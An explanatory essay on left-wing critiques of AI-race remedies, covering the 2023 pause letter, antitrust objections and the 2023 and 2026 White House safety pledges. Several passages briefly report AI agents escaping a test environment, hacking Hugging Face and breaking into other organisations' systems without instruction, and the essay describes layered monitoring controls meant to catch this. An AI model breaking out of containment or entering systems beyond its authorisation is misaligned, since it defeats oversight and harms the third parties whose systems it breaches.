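# Left critiques of lab agreements, pauses and other coordination remedies for AI races

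## AI races as a coordination problem and the left's objections to the remedies

An AI race is competition in which each developer speeds up, or cuts safety work, for fear of falling behind. The competitors are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many advocates of AI safety believe that these companies would take more care if each could count on the others to do the same. They therefore propose coordination remedies, which are arrangements for rival developers to slow down or take more care together. The four biggest labs have also endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours on 12 September 2026, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

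Critics on the left have objected that coordination to curb AI races can work as a cartel, protect the largest firms or leave the profit motive untouched. The left is divided, though, and some of its best-known politicians want a halt that goes further than anything the labs have offered.

### Why a lab that fears a race may still join it

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. The invented numbers below represent everything a lab cares about, including money, its own survival and public safety. Higher is better, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

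| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If lab B paces, lab A gets 4 by pacing and 6 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing therefore gains A an extra 2 whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both labs race, even if neither is reckless, and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each they would get if both paced.

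Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the reasoning to AI companies; all three worked at OpenAI at the time. They used letters where the table above has numbers. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's cooperating. Then A does better to cooperate if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

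where *a* is A's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when A cooperates alone, *c* when A defects alone and *d* when both defect. With the numbers in the table, the left side comes to 4*p* and the right side to 4*p* + 2. The right side is larger for every value of *p*, so no amount of trust is enough to make pacing pay.

The inequality also shows how to make cooperation more likely, and Askell and her co-authors named five ways: more trust (a higher *p*), a bigger shared gain from cooperation (*a*), less exposure for a lab that cooperates alone (a higher *b*), less advantage for a lab that defects alone (a lower *c*), and a worse outcome when everyone defects (a lower *d*). Suppose customers deserted any lab that raced alone, so that its payoff fell from 6 to 2. Trust, which made no difference under the original payoffs, would now matter, because racing would be worth 2 whatever B did and A would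 do better to pace whenever it put the chance of B's pacing above one half.

Askell and colleagues' model assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They admitted this may be false and offered their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. Modelling the race as a single round also makes the problem look worse than it is, since real labs interact repeatedly and can reward or punish one another. However, a lab may be unable to tell whether its rival is keeping an agreement. Drug companies also gain from speed but do not generally race to the bottom on safety, which the paper attributes to regulation, liability and market pressure having raised the minimum level of safety.

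In the 2019 paper, "cooperating" meant maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while companies continued to compete in research and development. Pacing requires more, because it limits the development itself.

Some writers call this kind of trap "Moloch", after a god to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice their children, because everyone in it gives up something precious and nobody gets ahead. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the usage to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which borrowed the image from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

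### The remedies

The proposals differ mainly in who makes the commitment and who could enforce it.

- *Single-firm promises.* One company publicly binds itself and hopes that others follow. This is a voluntary commitment, a promise that no authority can enforce as such. OpenAI made one in 2018, when it said that it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level general AI first. A lab that keeps such a promise alone risks the 0 in the table.
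- *Joint pledges.* Several companies promise the same thing at once. They may add practical cooperation, of which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources. Pledges can raise trust, but they do little to the payoffs.
- *Agreed pauses.* A pause is a halt, for a set time or until certain conditions hold, to training or releasing models above some level. The version that Anthropic described in 2026 would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped.
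- *Statutes.* A legislature makes care compulsory, and fines or other penalties cut the reward for racing alone. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds a legal advantage: companies that obey a binding law are plainly not conspiring with one another.
- *Treaties.* Governments bind each other, since a national law stops at the border and companies can move.
- *Profit-sharing schemes.* Firms agree in advance to give away part of any extraordinary gains. The best-known form is the windfall clause, a firm's promise to share any extraordinarily large profits. If a lone racer had to split its 6 equally with its rival, each would get 3, which is less than the 4 from pacing together.

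Other industries offer a little evidence on how far companies can police themselves. Askell and colleagues compared two American schemes, Responsible Care in chemicals and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and reported that observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. A likely reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. Two schemes in very different industries cannot prove much, but they suggest that a pledge works better when a regulator backs it.

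### Three objections

The cartel objection is that an agreement among rivals to slow down restricts competition for their own benefit. Both parts of this claim need support. A pause restricts output by design, as a cartel does, so the dispute is over who benefits. A price war is a trap with the same structure as the one in the table, but the public benefits when firms fail to cooperate, and antitrust law exists partly to stop them from cooperating.

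The objection would be stronger if prices rose after the agreement, if the labs saved money on development and paid it out to shareholders, or if the terms had no bearing on safety. It would be weaker if a measured danger triggered the slowdown, an outside body decided when it ended, and the labs gave up revenue they could otherwise have earned. In a 2026 comment for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, proposed similar tests, such as whether a collaboration restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit in which the plaintiffs point to possible harm to paying subscribers.

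Much of the argument concerns the labs' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a piece from the antimonopoly left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The exemption would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Even if Hanley and Rao are right about why the labs want it, a self-interested agreement could still reduce danger. Sincere motives also wouldn't guarantee that an agreement spared customers from harm. The two sides are closer on the exemption itself than the rhetoric suggests, since Felstead, who wants legal room for safety cooperation, also rejects any general exemption for AI labs.

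Unlike the two labs in the table, real labs do not start level. If companies agree to slow down while one of them is ahead, they may preserve its lead. This is one basis for the entrenchment objection, the claim that safety rules or agreements protect the leading firms from challengers. Another is cost, since a test or licence that a giant can easily afford may put a small developer out of business. Karpf (2026) raises the issue of timing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He observed that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

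This shows that Anthropic had something to gain, but not that a pact would shut anyone out. Better evidence would be whether new firms keep entering after a rule takes effect, and whether compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's budget than of a large one's. Signs of regulatory capture, where an industry controls its regulator or the writing of its own rules, would also support the objection. A rule that applies only to the largest developers, and that those developers lobby against, would be evidence against it.

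*Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a market-oriented essay from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes entry and rivalry in today's AI market, with OpenAI the most visible leader among consumers and Anthropic apparently ahead among business customers. This is decent evidence that the older technology giants had not shut out new competitors. It is less reassuring about a future pause, which might protect the current leaders, now including OpenAI and Anthropic.

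The profit-motive objection holds that a remedy fails if firms still gain by racing. In the table's terms, a promise will not last if racing is still worth 2 more than pacing. Safety advocates are familiar with this form of the objection, and most of the five factors in the 2019 paper are ways to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues warned, however, that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling.

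Socialists usually mean something stronger. The sociologist Nick Couldry, in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), argues that conflict with human ends is inevitable when companies develop very powerful computation almost exclusively for economic purposes. His main evidence is a September 2026 blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki warned that the company could rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning to check what they were doing, yet he proposed pacing instead of a halt, which Couldry attributes to competitiveness. Couldry also reports that three weeks later OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release, GPT-6.1 Astra, but he doubts that such restraint would survive greater pressure, such as on the eve of a stock-market flotation.

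One withheld model is weak evidence for either side. The objection would be stronger if labs repeatedly dropped their promises as rivals advanced. It would be weaker if profit-seeking firms kept up costly restraint for years, or if developers with no shareholders also raced. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without shareholders, which suggests that rivalry between states can drive a race by itself. Couldry could answer that he counts national economic competition among the economic ends he condemns. But the more his argument relies on rivalry between states, the less reason there is to expect that taking profit out of the labs would end the race.

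### Four strands of left criticism

Left critics weigh these objections differently depending on what they think the underlying harm is. It helps to distinguish four strands, although many writers belong to more than one.

Antimonopoly critics see the harm as concentrated private power. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue for governing the structure of the AI market with rules that apply before harm occurs. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, for example, proposes banning makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build products on) from entering related AI markets, and tougher scrutiny of Big Tech's mergers and partnerships. These critics make the cartel and entrenchment objections most forcefully. They do not necessarily oppose talks about safety, and Hanley and Rao offer a way to structure such talks.

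Socialists focus on ownership and profit, but they disagree sharply about the state. *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026), published by the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, argues that the campaign over AI catastrophe diverts legitimate worry about profit-seeking corporations to serve American imperialism. On that view, a remedy run by the US government is part of the problem. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, by contrast wants the US government to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental work.

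The labour and AI ethics strand focuses on people AI already affects: workers facing automation or surveillance, writers whose work companies took for training, and the poorly paid workers who prepare data. Some of its leading figures reject the premise that there is a dangerous race. Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), describes their charge of "criti-hype", the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's 2021 term for criticism that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are the most prominent critics making this charge about AI. Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

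That argument concerns what AI systems understand, while the case for coordination rests on what they do. Phillips recounts how a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The hack did not depend on whether the agents understood what they were doing. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes the political harm of dismissing AI: people who think the technology is fake have no reason to debate how to govern it. Phillips, who also writes from the left, wants organised labour and state regulation to confront the dangers together.

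Decolonial critics ask who supplies the material for AI and who gets to decide about it. One of them, Couldry, calls it predatory in Jacobin to take almost all human-produced content to train models, an argument he developed with Ulises Mejias in their book *Data Grab*. Others point to the conditions of data workers in the Global South, the poorer and formerly colonised countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A slower race would not by itself stop companies taking content or improve these conditions, and a pact among American companies would give those countries no say in its terms.

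Market conservatives make the cartel and entrenchment objections too. The Trump administration called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to entrench themselves, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump appointed chair of the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked its contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

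The shared suspicion leads to opposite policies. The International Center for Law & Economics essay is wary of state intervention to shape AI markets, while the AI Now Institute recommends it. Someone who calls a pause a cartel may therefore want much more public control of AI or much less, and readers can tell which only by knowing the speaker's politics.

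## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

The idea of an agreed pause reached a mass audience in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a nonprofit that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public model. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

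### What FLI asked for

FLI called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Work on smaller models and sales of existing products could continue. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

During the six months, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. FLI also wanted governments to make lasting changes: a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

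The letter did not say who would verify the pause, which government or agency would order the moratorium, or what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, as a rough measure of a model's power. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so an inspector would have needed the company's records to determine the limit.

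FLI's reasoning followed the prisoner's dilemma. It believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. But as with other joint pledges, a lab would still have gained by racing while the others paused. Only the government moratorium could have changed the payoffs, and it was the least developed part of the plan.

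FLI cited a precedent from the 1970s, when scientists voluntarily halted some experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on safety rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. However, most of those scientists worked in universities and were not competing for customers.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first work in FLI's reference list was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a rebuttal on 31 March through the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google in a dispute over the paper. All four belong to the labour and AI ethics strand of criticism.

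DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* begins with present harms, which it says "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the statement's list of these harms: exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. Halting future training runs would not have remedied any of them.

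FLI replied that it cared about present harms too and had supported the EU's AI Act, among other measures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the letter, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that regulation would help reduce documented harms such as discrimination. The objection therefore depends on whether alarm about the future reduces action on present harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, from the antimonopoly strand, said it does, by distracting from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

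The early evidence suggests the opposite, though it is thin. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that civil society groups in America and Europe pressed lawmakers to rein in OpenAI in the days after the letter appeared. But the critics could fairly say that the workers who label OpenAI's data got little from the attention, since pressure on the company does not by itself raise their pay.

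The four authors objected to FLI's suggestion that society needed time to "adapt" to AI, because they did not accept that the public's role was to adjust to whatever a few privileged people decided to build. FLI had written that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", but its plan had the labs help write the safety protocols, which would have given them influence over their own rules. It is reasonable to worry that this would lead to regulatory capture, even with outside auditors.

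The authors also attacked the letter's backers, calling FLI a "longtermist organization" in a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority of our time, in part because so many people may live then. The four authors consider it a dangerous ideology that neglects people alive today. The philosopher Émile Torres went further in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, arguing that longtermists had promoted human-level AI as humanity's saviour, attracted billionaires to the project and then panicked at its speed. Longtermism may explain why FLI put extinction ahead of wages, but it is not evidence about whether a pause would have made anyone safer, and many people signed for reasons unrelated to the far future.

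The authors wanted regulation instead of a pause. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, quotes their demands that companies disclose their training data and model architectures, make clear when people are encountering synthetic media, and answer for what their products put out. Some of these demands match FLI's own, and the authors said they agreed on watermarking, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They disagreed with FLI about the race itself, which they described as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". This is a mild form of the profit-motive objection, since they asked for regulation to shape companies' choices rather than public ownership.

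Their remedy, liability, had one advantage over the pause in that it reduces the reward for racing while others hold back. A company that must pay for the damage its products do earns less by rushing them out. But liability works best for harms that a victim can trace to a company and sue over. It offers much less protection against a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

The charge of hype holds up better for the AI systems of 2023 than for those that followed. The four authors mocked the phrase "powerful digital minds", and Bender agreed that the labs were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone was building such a mind. FLI's own president, the physicist Max Tegmark, later gave them some support on GPT-4. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* in July 2026, he cited a paper he had co-written that put GPT-4 only 27% of the way to human-level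 general intelligence. But the letter was about GPT-4's successors, which now prove new theorems and have hacked outside companies without being instructed to.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against containment

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptics about AI hype rather than critics of capitalism, but they share the ethicists' concern for workers. Within days of the letter, they replied to FLI in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They later summed up their position by calling AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

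Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that misinformation, jobs and safety were the right topics, but thought it had focused on the wrong risks within each. On misinformation, they worried about people trusting careless output rather than about propaganda, as FLI did. The news site CNET, for example, had found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted with an automated tool. On jobs, FLI asked whether machines should take them all, while Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment and to workers paid less than $2 an hour to filter toxic material for ChatGPT. They suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts. On safety, they feared that hackers would hijack AI assistants connected to people's data, whereas FLI feared losing control of civilisation.

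In a tweet that Techdirt quotes, Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. His division between the two is hard to maintain after the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which was both a security failure of the kind that he and Kapoor had warned about and a case of a developer losing control of its system.

They also made a practical argument that the ethicists had not. They wrote that a pause treats AI like nuclear weapons, but that language models are far cheaper to build and the knowledge needed to build them had already spread. A model of roughly GPT-3's class could run on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred to regulate each use of AI through product safety and consumer protection law.

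The laptop example shows that a restriction on any fixed level of capability gets harder to enforce each year. It is a weaker objection to a temporary halt at the frontier, because only a handful of companies could reach the frontier. In a later report, the AI Now Institute named Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI as the key players and found that the list had hardly changed in two years. Six companies would have been few enough to negotiate together, but no one had the authority to make them do so.

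### Whether the letter served its signatories

Musk's AI work is the main evidence that the letter was self-serving. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reports that he registered X.AI in Nevada, with himself as sole director, in a filing dated 9 March 2023, which was 13 days before the date on the letter. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* adds, citing Insider, that he had bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter.

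A pause could have helped Elon Musk. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, observed that the limit fell just above OpenAI's best model, which gave other companies time to catch up, including several that employed signatories. This reverses the usual objection that such rules entrench the leader, since the pause would have held OpenAI back and helped its challengers. FLI maintained that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but Musk's company xAI, then two weeks old, would have been in no better position.

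PC Gamer reported that Musk's foundation gave FLI about $4.2 million in 2021, which made the foundation FLI's largest listed donor. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company". According to FLI, its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations.

Musk had something to gain from a delay at OpenAI. His motive is harder to establish, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma may sincerely want everyone to stop building AI and still build it. xAI became one of the leading companies without the help of a pause.

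There is better evidence for the other signatories. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, many of them academics.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, to prompt regulators to act or to get the public's attention. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe.

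The interviewees' worries overlapped heavily with those of the letter's critics. Most mentioned job losses, and several feared that a few companies were gaining more power than most states. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators and complained that huge companies were profiting from publicly funded science. So the letter's supporters and the ethicists disagreed less about what was wrong than their public quarrel suggested.

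The study was a course paper that was not peer reviewed, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was very small and biased. People with a commercial motive would also have had little reason to admit it to two students. The interviews make it implausible that self-interest explains the letter as a whole, but they cannot rule it out as a motive for any particular executive.

### Why no pause followed

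No major lab stopped. Gizmodo (2023) found that by October 2023 OpenAI had pressed ahead with newer models, while Meta and Amazon had moved more resources into AI. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, had given Struckman and Kupiec the simplest explanation, which was that the companies did not trust one another to stop. FLI gave them no way to check on their rivals and set no penalty for carrying on, and no government imposed the moratorium. Even full compliance might have changed little at first, since an OpenAI spokesperson said when the letter came out that the company was not training GPT-5.

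Six months after the letter, Tegmark said that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal was to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, and he counted Senate hearings as a success. By then it was convenient for him to say he had expected little, but the signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec much the same in the spring.

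Tegmark blamed the money to be made by racing and the lobbyists who used fear of China to derail regulation. He now wanted companies to be required to meet safety standards before release, as drug makers must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. He also wanted oversight of the big buyers of AI chips and legal liability for mass harm. A company that could not yet meet the standards would have to pause. This plan answered the profit-motive objection better than the letter had, because a company that skipped the safety work could not sell the system.

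Other advocates also called for government action. In October 2023 a paper whose authors included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, argued that governments should license powerful models and, if necessary, halt their development, according to a report quoted on Slashdot. The ethicists had less to reconsider because they had never wanted a pause. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* restated their position that regulation should focus on wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography.

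### The demands that returned

The GPT-4 threshold and the six-month term are now obsolete, as the labs passed that threshold long ago. In October 2025, FLI renewed the demand for a halt in its statement on superintelligence, this time to last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, rather than for a fixed term. The call for the labs to slow down together returned in July 2026, this time from inside the industry, when more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI company employees asked the US government to back international efforts to build the means to "deliberately pace" development.

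In his July 2026 interview, Tegmark still called for safety standards before release, and he had added a ban on AI that improves itself without human help to his demands. He described a coalition for regulation ranging from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. He also said that Chinese law now requires labels on AI-generated content, one of the letter's smaller demands.

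FLI's language has also moved closer to that of its early critics. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns against replacing people in ever more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", a complaint Gebru and her co-authors made three years earlier.

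## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The US government responded to the alarm about AI in spring 2023 with a joint pledge instead of a moratorium. On 21 July 2023, four months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, President Biden's White House announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a second pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

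Neither pledge limits how fast a lab may develop AI, so both call for cooperation, as Askell and her co-authors define it, rather than pacing. The cartel objection barely applies to them, since nobody agreed to produce less. Left critics have mostly argued that the companies had too much say over the terms and lose too little by ignoring them.

### The eight promises of 2023

Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* names the original seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

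1. test models for dangers before release, with help from outside experts;
2. share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run it;
4. make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
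6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the promises are much harder to keep than others. The last promise covers something the companies hoped to sell anyway, while guarding model weights against a determined foreign intelligence service would be expensive and would slow down a lab's own researchers. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

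### The step in between: Seoul, 2024

In May 2024, at a summit of governments in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety policy that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments.

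The 2023 pledges listed steps for companies to take before releasing a model. The Seoul commitments added a condition under which a company would have to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds and could later rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how few consequences a suspected breach would have. The company released the model in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. In an open letter that August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, and no further action followed.

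### The accord of September 2026

The second White House pledge came after several companies had lost control of models. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. All three companies had promised in 2023 to test their models before release, but these incidents began during testing.

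Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The sixth was Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- *Internal controls.* The company monitors each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. It looks for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
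- *An internal team.* Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- *An external auditor.* An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
- *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and see that the company acts on them.

Each layer is meant to catch failures in the one before it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety team that reports to directors can take such warnings to them when executives will not listen. This protection is weaker at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and the directors therefore depend on him for their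 seats.

The design closely resembles the rules for company accounts that the United States adopted after the Enron fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee the audit. The accord has similar committees, but it lacks the act's federal board to inspect auditors and its possible prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

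When reporters asked Trump whether the agreement was binding, he said it was "morally" binding. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also quotes him describing it as "almost like a constitution".

### The two pledges compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, later 16 | Six companies |
| Who wrote the terms | The White House, in talks with the companies | Mainly Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials |
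| Who checks | No one regularly, though outside experts help test models | An internal team, an auditor hired by the company and a board committee |
| What a breach costs | No set penalty | No set penalty |
| Relation to law | Promises last until regulation covers the same issues | Turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time |

The accord provides for better checking, but the company hires the auditor, the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. This limits the accord's effect on a race, because an audit cannot raise rivals' trust if only the audited company reads it.

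The accord is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because its signatories promised to fix the problems they find but not to withhold a model they cannot fix.

The pledges differ most strikingly in who wrote them. The idea for the 2026 pledge came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the executives agreed to it, and that Huang gathered support among the guests. Officials helped shape the text.

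Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump about a stricter alternative, a national AI regulator that the White House was considering in August. The plan was modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Zuckerberg raised objections in a phone call, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He argued that the people appointed to run the regulator should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the plan.

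This is better evidence of regulatory capture than anything in the 2023 episode. In 2023 Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, complained to Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded". Three years later one of them wrote the first draft. Terms drafted by someone wary of regulation are likely to be close to the least the industry could offer. Zuckerberg defended this by saying he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and a low common standard can be better than none. But Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, did not sign this time, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch.

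The table lists "no set penalty," but breaking a voluntary promise can still cost a company a lot of money if an agency is willing to pursue it for years. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise can count as deception. In 2011 it charged Facebook (now Meta) with breaking its privacy promises. The company settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

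It is hard to say whether this FTC is willing to act. One day after the accord, it announced an inquiry into AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruberry (2026) calls this the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under Biden, advised taking the inquiry with "a huge grain of salt", because her successor has said that Trump alone decides what the agency does. If she is right, the consequences of breaking the accord depend largely on Trump, who praised the companies for policing themselves.

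### Whether companies kept mainly the cheap promises

When the 2023 commitments came out, Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told the Associated Press that a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" was not enough. She wanted a much wider public debate, which she expected to raise issues that companies would almost certainly not volunteer to address because doing so might affect their business models. Her argument implies that a voluntary pledge will contain mostly promises that do little to threaten companies' business, and that companies will neglect any that threaten it more.

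*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of how the companies behaved. It scores all 16 signatories on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The original seven companies did considerably better than those that joined later. Scores were lowest by far for model weight security, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

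The low scores for weight security do not show that companies broke that promise, because the researchers could score only what companies made public, and there are good reasons to keep quiet about security. A lab with excellent defences that described none of them would have scored zero. The scores fit Kak's argument, since weight security is among the most expensive of the eight promises, but they are weak evidence for it. They do show that outsiders cannot tell whether companies kept the promise, which is a serious failing in a public pledge. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

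The high scores are no easier to interpret, because a company can publish the right documents and still lose control of its models. OpenAI led the ranking, but a year later its agents were breaking into other organisations' systems.

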